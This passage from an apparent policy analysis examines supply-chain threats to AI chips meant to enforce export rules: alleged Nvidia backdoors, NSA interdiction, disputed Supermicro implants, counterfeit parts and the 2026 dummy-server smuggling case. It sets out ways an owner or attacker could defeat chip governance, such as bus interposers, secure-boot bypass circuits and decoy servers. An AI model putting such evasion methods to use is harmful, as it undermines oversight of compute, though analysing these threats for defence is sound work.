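An owner who fears the chipmaker may instead worry that the chip contains an undisclosed control. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful relative of the H100 designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, along with claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It asked Nvidia for an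 explanation and documents but published no technical evidence.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that kill switches and secret backdoors would be a gift to hackers. He distinguished them from optional software that the customer controls.

China's suspicion had some basis. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act two months earlier, and researchers were openly proposing chips that would stop working without a licence. But proposals for future chips aren't evidence about the H20, and a documented licensing feature wouldn't be a trojan. Nvidia also had a strong commercial reason not to hide a control in its chips, since it could lose the Chinese market if the control were discovered. A government might still have secretly ordered Nvidia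 to hide one, in which case Nvidia would be expected to deny it.

China's claim that the chips contain a backdoor would be easier to prove than Nvidia's denial. China would only need to demonstrate one working backdoor, ideally on chips that neutral engineers had bought themselves, so nobody could say it was added later. Nvidia would have to show that no such circuit exists among billions of transistors. Publishing the design wouldn't be enough. Corbet (2019), in *Huang*, quotes Huang as saying that even a processor's complete set of masks, the patterns that a foundry prints from, is "meaningless without a practical method to verify" that the chip matches them.

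Puschner's method isn't enough here, because the suspect is the company that wrote the design file. Chinese inspectors would have to study the design for hidden functions and then check that the chips match it, but Nvidia is unlikely to give its most valuable secrets to a government that is promoting its competitors.

Showing that a chip has no hardware trojan wouldn't settle the argument, because Nvidia signs the firmware and could add a remote control in a later release. Nvidia later decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign customers. That doesn't contradict the denial, since the tool is public, but it shows that an optional feature can become compulsory.

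A governed chip would face this suspicion from its first day on sale, because it really would contain a control that serves someone other than its owner. If the maker documented the control, buyers would know what the chip is supposed to do. To persuade them that it does nothing else, the maker would have to open the design, the firmware and a random sample of chips to inspection by engineers the buyers trust.

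## Interception in transit and implants on circuit boards

Even if inspectors open a random sample of chips at the packaging plant and find nothing wrong, someone could still tamper with the rest as they pass through board and server factories, warehouses, customs and perhaps a reseller on the way to the data centre. A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who could touch a device during that journey. It limits the suspects if a device is tampered with, though it doesn't prove that nobody on the record did so. If the record has a gap, someone not listed in it could have had access.

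Interdiction means opening a shipment on its way to the customer in order to alter it. The interceptor might load different firmware or fit an implant, a component secretly added to a finished board or system. An implant is usually easier to add and to find than a circuit inside a chip package.

Gaps in custody are easy to create. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace AI servers reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer a year earlier. Gigabyte didn't know how the servers had reached Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. People who handle the goods may also lie. In one smuggling case, the US Department of Justice alleges that a man agreed to have the people inspecting mislabelled Nvidia GPUs conceal that the GPUs were going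 to China.

### One customer's shipment or a whole product line

An attacker can alter the machines going to one customer, or alter a product at the factory so that every customer receives the change.

| | One customer's shipment | A whole product line |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A carrier, warehouse or customs office | The factory or the design files |
| Main cost | Skilled labour on every unit | Preparation, then little per unit |
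| People who could reveal it | A small team | Factory staff, designers and suppliers |
| People who could find it | The target | Any customer, repairer or researcher |

How long the alterations stay secret depends largely on how many boards are altered. Suppose each altered board has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching someone who examines it closely enough to notice. With five altered boards, the chance that nobody notices is 0.999^5, or 99.5%. With 5,000 boards, it is 0.7%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the gap between the two results would be wide for any plausible figure.

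### What the NSA documents show

The best evidence of interdiction comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA) itself. An internal article from June 2010, NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), describes the practice:

1. The agency intercepts servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to a target.
2. It sends them to a secret location, where staff install "beacon implants" in them.
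3. Staff repack the equipment and send it on to the original destination.

The article includes photographs of people opening a package and of the station where they fitted the implants. It also describes a beacon that called back after several months and let the agency explore the network around it. The fuller version that Der Spiegel published in January 2015 identified the buyer as Syria's state telecommunications company. The manager in the unit who wrote the article calls these operations "some of the most productive" it carried out. The manager may be boasting about the results, but would have little reason to invent the practice for colleagues.

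The article became public in May 2014. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) reports that Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama and that the company began shipping some equipment to fake addresses. A fake address helps because an interceptor has to know which box is going to the target. It would be of little use to a buyer of ten thousand GPUs, because few buildings could receive them.

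In December 2013, Der Spiegel published an NSA catalogue of spying tools dating from 2008 and 2009. The tools were for use on computers and network equipment from Cisco, Dell, Juniper, Hewlett-Packard and Huawei, and one, IRONCHEF, targeted computer motherboards (KPBS, 2013). Another, COTTONMOUTH-I, was a USB plug with a hidden radio, priced at $1,015,000 for fifty, or $20,300 each. The agency could afford that for a few important targets, but ten thousand machines would cost $203 million. The catalogue shows that the agency had the tools, but not how often it used each one.

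Some of the tools could be installed without access to the shipment. HEADWATER was a software backdoor for Huawei routers. According to the catalogue page quoted by Schneier (2014) in *HEADWATER*, NSA staff sent it over the internet and installed it in the router's "boot ROM" with an upgrade command. The boot ROM must therefore have been rewritable. A perfect custody record wouldn't have prevented the installation, but a signature check stored in memory that can't be rewritten might have.

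### The Supermicro allegations

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that China's military had attacked a product line by hiding a chip the size of a grain of rice on server motherboards during their manufacture in China for Supermicro, a Californian company. The chip supposedly looked like a signal conditioning coupler, an ordinary small component, and let spies contact the server and change its operating system. Bloomberg's 17 unnamed sources included six current or former national security officials, two people at Amazon's cloud business and three at Apple (Meyer, 2018, *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*). According to Bloomberg, Amazon and Apple had both found the chips in 2015.

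The denials were unusually specific:

- Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips in its servers, had never contacted the FBI about such a discovery and was under no gag order. Its best guess was that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 incident involving an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory.
- Amazon had supposedly learned of the chips while buying Elemental, a video-compression firm. AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* replied that it had commissioned only one outside security report on Elemental, which identified no modified hardware.
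- Supermicro hired investigators to test a sample of its motherboards, including the model pictured in the article and boards bought by companies that the article named. They found no malicious hardware, Supermicro (2018) told customers. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, identifies the investigators as the firm Nardello.
- The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies, and Britain's cyber security agency backed Apple and Amazon.

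These companies had commercial reasons to deny the story, and a government might lie to protect an investigation. But the wording of the denials left the companies little room to backtrack, as Krebs (2018) pointed out. Apple's statement about gag orders also rules out the most obvious excuse for a false denial. Although Supermicro paid for its test, the test is decent evidence against implants across a whole product line, but weak evidence against implants on a few boards, which a sample would probably miss.

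Joe FitzPatrick, one of the few experts Bloomberg named, also had doubts. He had explained to the reporters how a hardware implant might work in theory, and he later said that the published attack "didn't make sense" and matched his hypothetical example suspiciously closely (Fleishman, 2018, *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story*). Bloomberg stood by its reporting and said it had conducted more than 100 interviews.

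In February 2021 the same reporters published a longer history, alleging that the Defense Department had found in 2010 that secret chips on Supermicro boards were making thousands of its servers send data to China. They also alleged that Intel had a similar incident in 2014 and that the FBI had opened an investigation in 2012. DatacenterDynamics notes that this time several technology employees said the FBI had briefed them. Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and quoted the NSA as saying it couldn't confirm that the incident had occurred. Bloomberg didn't try to strengthen its claims about Apple and Amazon. In *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, Hackett (2021) asked why no spy chip had appeared in public.

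The most serious problem with Bloomberg's Supermicro story is still that no independent researcher has publicly examined one of the allegedly altered motherboards. Wiping a disk can remove the traces of a software break-in, but thousands of altered boards would be physical objects that people could find. *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (Schneier, 2018) argues that a photograph would already have appeared, and that there are easier ways to add backdoors. The lack of a specimen counts heavily against the claim of mass implantation, but much less against the possibility that investigators quietly removed a handful of altered boards. The China Project's *China's alleged supply chain hack* describes it as increasingly likely that investigators had uncovered some supply-chain operation involving Supermicro, but calls the details murky.

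US prosecutors brought smuggling charges against Supermicro's co-founder in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Those charges are unrelated and are not evidence of implants.

### Demonstrations of small implants

The general method works, whatever happened at Supermicro. In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson presented a prototype implant that sat between a Supermicro board's management controller and the flash memory that stores the controller's firmware. The implant altered data as the controller read it, which let him run his own commands. He used a programmable chip that was much too large to hide, but argued that a custom-made version could be tiny.

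Monta Elkins, another security researcher, showed in October 2019 how little an implant could cost. He took a chip about five millimetres across from a $2 circuit board and soldered it inside a Cisco firewall. When the firewall started, the chip posed as an administrator and created an account that an attacker could use. His soldering tool cost about $150 and his microscope $40.

Both demonstrations show that such an implant is technically possible, but they aren't evidence that China put one on a Supermicro motherboard. They also targeted equipment that accepted what the implant supplied, whereas a GPU with secure boot would check the signature on its firmware.

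### Exploding pagers

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded almost simultaneously. The group's walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed about 40 people and injured more than 3,000, many of them civilians. That November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

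Reuters reported that the battery packs in Hezbollah's pagers contained a thin sheet of plastic explosive between two cells. Hezbollah had put pagers through airport-style scanners after they arrived in February and found nothing suspicious. A state had altered thousands of devices, and a buyer that was looking for tampering failed to detect it for about seven months.

Israeli intelligence reportedly ran the companies that made and sold the pagers, so the devices were probably not intercepted in transit, and even an unbroken custody record would have started with the attacker. The altered pagers also went to one customer, so independent researchers were unlikely to take one apart. A large order of AI servers similarly sends thousands of nearly identical machines to a single buyer.

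The pager attack is better evidence about access and secrecy than about computer implants. An implant in a server would have to remain unnoticed while the machine did demanding work every day. It might also have to get past a signature check or avoid disturbing a processor's signals, neither of which an explosive charge has to do.

### Trackers in AI shipments

Governments can also intercept shipments to enforce rules on chips. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips that they suspected were going to China illegally. The report, carried in full by The Citizen as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, cites two people with direct knowledge of the tactic and five others in the server trade. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers containing Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes, smaller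 ones in the packaging, and others inside the servers.

A tracker hidden inside a server is an implant, even if it isn't connected to the server's circuits, while one stuck to the box doesn't alter the machine. Reuters couldn't establish who had fitted the trackers or where along the route. US agents sometimes need only administrative approval to install a tracker, and sometimes obtain a judge's warrant, which makes the evidence easier to use in court.

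These sources are unnamed, as Bloomberg's were, but the report has better support. Reuters cited a court decision about a tracker that US customs officers put in a Hughes Aircraft shipment in 1985, and one source had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from AI servers. In a 2025 smuggling case, an affidavit quotes a message telling a defendant to look carefully for trackers on servers containing H200 chips. The message proves only that smugglers expected trackers, but the public record on Supermicro contains even less evidence. Dell said it was unaware of a government programme to put trackers in its shipments. Nvidia said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products" (The Nation's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025)). Neither statement denies that the authorities installed trackers.

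Trackers work on chips that have no governance features, so they are useful now. But resellers can find and remove them, and two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers. Secret trackers also give foreign buyers a reason to distrust any governed chip from the United States. A location check that the maker documents openly would damage that trust less, but buyers who have found hidden devices in their servers may not believe the documentation.

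### What an implant could do to a governed server

The management controller would be a good target, because it can restart the server and passes attestation reports to the regulator. An implant that took over the controller could block those reports but, like a dishonest owner, couldn't forge them without the GPU's identity key.

If someone other than the owner hid an implant on the wires to the GPU's firmware memory, it would be a bus interposer, so an on-die root of trust and anti-rollback counter would protect against it just as they do against one the owner installed.

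Stopping a governed chip would be much easier for an implant than making it run without a licence. In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its licence. An implant that switched ten thousand GPUs off and on again could wipe out what remained of their licences without breaking any cryptography. Ordinary servers would be working again within minutes, but governed ones would have to wait for new licences, and the same implant might block their delivery. A rival government could find this disruption more useful than a few thousand unlicensed chips.

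### Who needs custody

An owner who wants to evade the rules has little use for interdiction, because the machine is already in the owner's building, where a technician can fit an interposer without a delivery deadline. For a regulator who mainly suspects the owner, a custody record loses most of its value at delivery, since the owner can then access the machine at any time. After that, the regulator would have to rely on seals, cameras and repeated inspections.

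That is a good argument against spending much on secure shipping to stop owners from cheating, but it doesn't apply when the owner is the possible victim. A Chinese data centre might fear that American officials had opened its servers, and an American one might fear sabotage by China. Either would want a custody record starting at the factory. It would also want to inspect randomly chosen boards after delivery, because the record wouldn't reveal changes made at the factory.

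The regulator's own network taps and power sensors also need protection, because the owner might tamper with them on the way to its site. The owner might also suspect that they contain spying devices. The regulator could, for example, deliver ten identical sensors under seals from both sides. The owner would choose five at random to take apart, and the regulator's staff would keep the other five in sight until they had installed them. This would reassure the owner about spying devices, provided that the regulator couldn't predict the owner's choice. The regulator would still have to guard the installed sensors for as long as it relied on their readings.

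## Counterfeit parts and the record of defence procurement

A custody record also protects buyers from counterfeits, parts that aren't what the seller claims, which are much more common than implants. People still argue over whether the Supermicro implants existed, but nobody disputes that counterfeit parts do. American investigators have found suspected counterfeits in missile computers, cargo planes and a helicopter's night-vision system.

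A part is counterfeit if somebody misrepresents its origin, condition, grade or identity. There are six main types:

- **Recycled parts:** someone strips a used part from old equipment and sells it as new.
- **Re-marked parts:** the part carries a false label, such as a newer date, a higher speed or another maker's name.
- **Overproduced parts:** a contract factory makes more than the brand's owner ordered and sells the extra itself.
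- **Rejects:** the part failed its maker's tests, and someone sells it as good.
- **Copies:** another firm makes the part, sometimes from a stolen design.
- **Parts with forged paperwork:** the certificate of origin or the test report is false, whatever the part itself may be.

These kinds of counterfeit overlap, since a recycled part usually needs a new label. A part that is only faulty isn't counterfeit, and the Department of Energy (2025) excluded such parts when it searched two decades of its own incident records for counterfeits. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 112–81* (2011) requires the Defense Department's definition of a counterfeit part to include used parts sold as new.

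The usual motive for counterfeiting is profit. A counterfeiter wants the part to work until the buyer has paid, whereas the designer of a hardware trojan wants it to perform a specific function later and may not care about the price. An ordinary counterfeit could still harm a governed chip by accident. If a worn-out voltage regulator failed, the chip would lose power and, in Petrie's design, the rest of its licence.

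### The Senate's count and GAO's shopping trip

*The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, reports about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits, covering more than a million parts from more than 650 suppliers. Committee staff collected the cases by asking some large defence contractors, and some of the companies that test parts for them, what they had found over two years. The staff then traced about 100 of the cases back through the supply chain. More than 70% led to China, and most of the rest led to places known for reselling Chinese parts.

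Much of the raw material for the counterfeit parts was electronic waste. Workers in China took old boards apart by hand, washed the parts, sanded off the markings, recoated the tops and printed new labels.

One batch of transistors shows how easily a buyer could lose track of where a part came from. A company in Shenzhen sold them to a British distributor, which sold them to a Californian dealer. The dealer sold them to a firm in Massachusetts, which sent them to a recycler as scrap in a 72-pound mixed lot. The recycler thought the packaging looked original and sold them as new to a subcontractor in Texas, which built them into filters for the helicopter's night-vision system. Neither the prime contractor, Raytheon, nor the Defense Department knew where the transistors had come from until the committee investigated.

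Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), tried buying parts itself. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how it invented a company, complete with staff and a website, and joined two online trading platforms. Its requests drew replies from 396 vendors, 334 of them in China. It chose from among the cheapest offers and bought 16 parts:

| What GAO asked for | Parts bought | Result |
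|---|---|---|
| Obsolete or rare parts with real part numbers | 7 | All suspect counterfeit |
| Real part numbers, with dates after production had ended | 5 | All suspect counterfeit |
| Part numbers that no maker had ever used | 4 | Vendors supplied all four |

None of the 16 parts GAO bought was genuine, though "suspect counterfeit" was the strongest term its laboratory used. Nine of the orders were for parts that didn't exist, so an honest vendor couldn't have filled them. Those nine show that some vendors will claim to supply whatever a buyer requests. Only the other seven test whether a buyer who asks for a real part gets one, and all seven failed, which is still a terrible result.

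### Why one test is not enough

The laboratory ran up to nine tests on each of the 12 parts with real part numbers. Adding up its results gives:

| Test | What it looks for | Parts tested | Parts that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Scratches, mismatched colours, poor lettering | 12 | 12 |
| Electron microscope, outside only | Traces of sanding | 12 | 10 |
| Opening the package | A wrong or inconsistent die | 12 | 9 |
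| Elemental analysis | The wrong metal in the connecting pins | 12 | 6 |
| X-ray | Dies that differ in size or shape | 12 | 3 |
| Ordinary solvents | Markings or coatings that come off | 6 | 4 |
| A stronger solvent | Tougher coatings | 4 | 3 |
| Soldering | Pins that don't take solder | 12 | 1 |
| Measuring the package | Wrong dimensions | 12 | 1 |

Visual inspection caught every fake that GAO bought, but this makes the method look better than it is, because the fakes were cheap and GAO hired specialists to examine them. An overproduced part comes off the same production line as a genuine one, so it may look perfect.

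| Type | Best evidence | What it may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | Signs of wear or resurfacing | Electrical tests |
| Re-marked | Solvents, or the die inside | Electrical tests under easy conditions |
| Overproduced | The maker's production records | Every physical test |
| Reject | Electrical tests over the full rated range | Visual inspection and X-ray |
| Copy | Comparison with a genuine die | Simple electrical tests |
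| Forged paperwork | A call to the firm named on the document | Every test of the part |

Electrical testing shows whether a part works, which is what buyers care about most, but it often fails to catch counterfeits. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* for ERAI, a company that collects reports of bad parts from the electronics trade, found that 24% of the suspect counterfeits reported that year had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one. The rest had no reported result, so about two-thirds of those with a result had passed. The true share may be higher, because companies often leave tests that parts passed out of their reports.

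A used part that works when tested may still fail early. BAE Systems, which made an ice detector for a Navy patrol aircraft, found that dozens of its Xilinx chips were used ones made to look new. Xilinx told the Senate Armed Services Committee that such chips might work at first, but that predicting how long they would last could be almost impossible.

Even a good test can miss counterfeits if the seller chooses the sample. A supplier in Shenzhen picked 18 memory chips for testing before a sale to L-3 Communications, a defence contractor, and all 18 were authentic. The supplier then sold L-3 more than ten thousand chips, which turned out to be counterfeit. L-3's rules at the time didn't require another independent test.

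### Why neither figure gives a rate

Suppose buyers receive N parts and a fraction p of them are counterfeit. If somebody notices a counterfeit with probability d, and reports one that they have noticed with probability r, the expected number of reported parts is

R = N × p × d × r.

Suppose buyers receive a million parts, of which 1% are counterfeit. If they notice half of the counterfeits and report a tenth of those they notice, the number of reports, R, is 500. R is also 500 if 10% of the parts are counterfeit and buyers notice only one in twenty, with the same reporting rate. We therefore can't tell from R alone whether counterfeits are rare and often noticed or common and mostly missed.

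The Senate committee's count of a million parts is R for the companies it asked, which its chairman, Carl Levin, called "just a slice" of the industry. The committee didn't publish N, and it couldn't count counterfeits that nobody had noticed. The number of cases is even harder to interpret. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010), an earlier survey, warned that one incident could involve a single part or a thousand. One Shenzhen company supplied about 84,000 of the Senate's million parts, or roughly 8%.

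GAO's sample has a denominator, but it isn't random. GAO took cheap offers for scarce parts on two open platforms and bought nothing directly from a manufacturer or an authorised dealer. In a random sample, seven bad parts out of seven would be strong evidence that most such offers are bad, since that would happen only about 5% of the time even if 65% of them were bad. GAO itself warns against using its results to estimate how common counterfeits are.

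### What changed after 2011

Congress put new rules into the defence act that President Obama signed on 31 December 2011. They work in three ways:

- **Liability.** A contractor generally can't charge the government for counterfeit parts or for the work of replacing them. Taxpayers had just paid nearly $2.7 million to fix missile computers that contained suspect memory chips.
- **Sourcing.** Contractors should buy from the original maker or its authorised dealers when they can. Otherwise they should use trusted suppliers, and defence officials may audit how they choose them, under the text from U.S. Congress (2011).
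- **Reporting.** Anyone in the contracting chain who has reason to suspect a counterfeit must report it within 60 days, both to the authorities and to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a shared database of problem parts.

Two standards from SAE International, an engineering body, support these rules. AS5553 covers how a company avoids counterfeits. It ranks suppliers by risk, so that a part from an unfamiliar broker gets more testing than one from an authorised dealer. AS6171 standardises the tests, because laboratories had been doing them very differently. One contractor had sent the same defective parts to several laboratories to compare how well they identified counterfeits.

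GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) explains that the Defense Department didn't apply the rules to contractors until 2014, and then only to prime contractors under certain accounting standards, which generally meant those with at least $50 million of government contracts. These firms had to pass the requirements down to their subcontractors, but smaller prime contractors were exempt. Some contractors thought much of the risk lay with smaller firms. According to ERAI, lawmakers have amended the provisions every year since, so some of these details may have changed.

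### Whether the problem shrank

GAO found 526 suspect counterfeit reports in GIDEP for fiscal years 2011 to 2015, most of them from the first two years. Contractors and defence agencies said they were encountering fewer counterfeits, partly because they had become more selective about independent distributors. This explanation is plausible because 88% of the suppliers named in the reports were independent distributors.

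But several things could have reduced reporting without reducing the number of counterfeits:

- Attention from Congress had prompted contractors to search their old stock in 2011 and 2012, and they could do that only once.
- For a while in late 2010, early in the 2011 fiscal year, companies could report without naming the supplier, which temporarily raised the numbers.
- Some contractors feared that a supplier would sue them if a suspect part turned out to be genuine, despite the legal protection in the 2011 act.
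- The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies about 90% of the military's repair parts, filed only nine reports in five years. It preferred to wait for a criminal investigation, which could take five to seven years.

Another military database contained 268 reports labelled suspect counterfeit, of which GAO could match only ten to GIDEP. ERAI, which lets companies report anonymously, received more than 4,000 reports over roughly the same five years. ERAI also covers commercial electronics, and GAO didn't check its data, but such a large gap suggests r in the formula was very low for GIDEP.

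ERAI's own annual counts, which include substandard parts that may not be counterfeit, have hardly moved in recent years:

| Year | Parts reported to ERAI |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 768 |
| 2023 | 786 |
| 2024 | 1,055, or 807 without one batch of 248 fan assemblies |
| 2025 | 748 |

The 2022 total comes from ERAI and the 2023 total from Akhoundov's *2023 Annual Report*. Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* puts that year's increase at 25%, though the two totals give 34%. Excluding the fans, the fall in 2025 was only about 7%.

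Worldwide chip sales grew by about a quarter in 2025, so reports of counterfeits fell relative to sales. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that counterfeiting fell, because manufacturers file few of the reports and nobody knows how many buyers test their parts. The defence industry probably reduced its exposure to counterfeits by buying from fewer brokers.

### Counterfeit Cisco equipment

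The cases so far mostly involve simple parts that have no way to prove who made them. Cisco's network switches are a harder test, because their software checks that the hardware is authentic.

In May 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco equipment through at least 19 companies and dozens of online shops. The business took in more than $100 million, and some of the equipment reached hospitals, schools and the US military. According to prosecutors, his suppliers in China altered older, cheaper Cisco devices, some of them used, to pass as new and better models, and added components to get round Cisco's checks on software licences and hardware authenticity.

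F-Secure, a Finnish security company, showed in 2020 how such a bypass could work. An IT company had noticed that some of its switches stopped working after a software update. F-Secure took apart two counterfeits that had been passing Cisco's authenticity check and compared them with a genuine switch. In one of them, an extra circuit let the start-up code check genuine software and then changed part of what the switch loaded. The circuit exploited the same time-of-check to time-of-use gap that a bus interposer could exploit on a GPU board, but counterfeiters had already built it into a product on sale.

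F-Secure found no backdoor and concluded that the counterfeiters wanted money. That is more reassuring for the switches' owners than for a regulator of AI chips, because people with no apparent interest in spying had defeated secure boot when they couldn't sell the switches otherwise. If buyers would pay more for an AI chip without its licence check, a counterfeiter would have the same reason to remove the check and would make a much larger profit on each unit.

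The switches were discovered because their owner installed an update. An owner who had knowingly bought an unlocked AI chip would avoid doing that.

### How far the comparison holds for AI chips

Counterfeit defence parts are common when the maker has stopped producing a part that somebody still needs. In 2025, 60% of the parts reported to ERAI were obsolete. Data-centre GPUs are new, and an approved customer can order them from the maker or a server company. But a buyer in a country under export controls may have no lawful way to get one, much like an air force that needs parts for a 20-year-old radio. Another 36% of the parts in ERAI's count were still in production, so availability does not rule out counterfeits.

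Long chains of brokers are also less common in this market, because few firms make AI accelerators and large buyers deal with them or with well-known server builders. Smuggled chips are the exception, since they pass through resellers who have good reason to hide their origin. A buyer who has broken the law is also unlikely to report a fake to the police.

A GPU is harder to disguise than a transistor. A cheaper model with a false label would run too slowly or have too little memory, and the buyer would probably notice on the first day. If the GPU has an identity key on its die, the key can also be used to verify which chip it is. Akhoundov suggests that reports may not have risen with chip sales in 2025 partly because AI parts are harder to counterfeit, given their complexity and the controls on their sale. The point about complexity seems right, but controls on sale could also encourage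 counterfeiting by creating desperate buyers.

GPU buyers have also been defrauded. Repair technicians have opened GeForce RTX 4090 gaming cards sold as working and found the GPU and memory missing. A data centre that tests its hardware on delivery would catch such a crude fraud. ERAI's 2025 report doesn't single out any AI accelerator. It lists Supermicro among the brands that appeared in its reports for the first time, but gives no details of the parts, including whether they were counterfeit.

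The most likely fraud is a used GPU sold as new. It has the right die, the right speed and a genuine identity key, so it would pass a performance test and attestation. The supply of used GPUs will grow as data centres replace their older chips. Repairers already have many of the skills needed to make used boards look new. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China specialised in repairing banned Nvidia chips, and that one of them repaired up to 500 a month. Repair isn't fraud, but a buyer may not be able to tell a repaired board from a new one. The maker could help by publishing the date it first sold each chip, listed by the chip's identity.

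The cheaper parts on the board resemble the defence cases more closely than the GPU does. A governed chip that keeps its licence record in separate flash memory needs a flash chip with working replay protection. A re-marked chip without that feature might store data normally, and an ordinary electrical test wouldn't detect that the feature was missing. The GPU's firmware would have to test for replay protection and halt if the test failed. Buying such parts directly from their makers would cost very little compared with the GPU.

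The comparison is weakest on who is deceived. Defence procurement assumes that the buyer wants genuine parts, so making contractors pay for counterfeits gives them a reason to test. The buyer of an unlocked AI chip may know it is unlocked and want it, while the regulator believes it is governed. The same is true of decoy or relabelled servers. A buyer who knows this won't test the chip or report the seller, even under a 60-day deadline.

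A regulator would need records that don't depend on the owner's honesty. The maker could register each chip's identity at sale, and resellers could record each later sale. Repairers would have to report what they fix and what they scrap, because an owner could otherwise report a GPU as dead, have it repaired, and keep using it after the regulator had stopped counting it.

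## Passing ungoverned chips off as governed ones

A register of chips is useful to a regulator only if it matches the hardware. Every registered chip has to exist and be at its registered site, and every chip doing regulated work has to be in the register. If R is the set of registered chips, P the set of chips present at approved sites, and W the set of chips doing regulated work anywhere, the regulator needs

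R = P and W ⊆ R,

where ⊆ means that everything in W is also in R.

An inspector can check whether R = P by visiting the listed sites, but the list doesn't help in finding a building full of chips that nobody registered. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq, where the concentration of early inspections on particular facilities contributed to the failure to detect the country's secret weapons programme (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

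The United States has no such register of AI chips yet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, holds licence applications and export filings. BIS can use these to total what companies have shipped, but not to see what a site has today. Data centres with a special BIS approval must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules don't require such logs.

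### Four kinds of substitution

| Substitution | What is really there | What the regulator is led to believe | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | A dummy, after the real chip has left | The registered chip is still in place | Switching it on and sending a fresh challenge |
| Borrowed identity | An ungoverned chip with a copied key, or a device that relays challenges | A registered chip is answering | Response time, or a physical trait that is hard to copy |
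| False name | A controlled chip labelled as another product | The shipment needs no licence | Opening the box and reading the identity on the die |
| Transplant | A genuine die on a board without the safeguards | The whole governed assembly is intact | Checking the board and its other parts |

An owner can combine these. A decoy that relays challenges to the missing chip, for example, also borrows its identity.

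### The dummy servers

The best-documented decoys are in a criminal case that federal prosecutors in New York made public in March 2026. U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the charges against three men connected with Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". They allege that the scheme worked like this:

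1. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers from Supermicro, supposedly for that company's own use.
2. Supermicro sent the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, through its Taiwan facilities to the buyer.
3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.
4. The defendants and the buyer's executives prepared false records showing the buyer as the end user.

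Prosecutors say the buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often give the purchase total as the value of the diverted servers.

In another smuggling case, an order for 232 Supermicro servers totaled $61.8 million, or about $266,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 9,400 servers, with about 75,000 GPUs if each server held eight. The true number is probably lower, because some of the servers contained newer and more expensive chips.

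To deceive Supermicro's compliance team, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposed to be storing the servers. Some stood in a rented warehouse for a Supermicro audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men unpacking the replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking them in Supermicro's boxes.

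According to the indictment, as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, this second staging took place in December 2025, and Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts covering export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and his sentencing is set for September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Supermicro's board. Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known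 about the scheme.

Liaw's trial was due to start in November, but Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that it moved to March 2027 because of a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro. Other outlets don't seem to have confirmed the new date. Prosecutors have also sent subpoenas to Nvidia, which they regard as a witness rather than a target (The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*).

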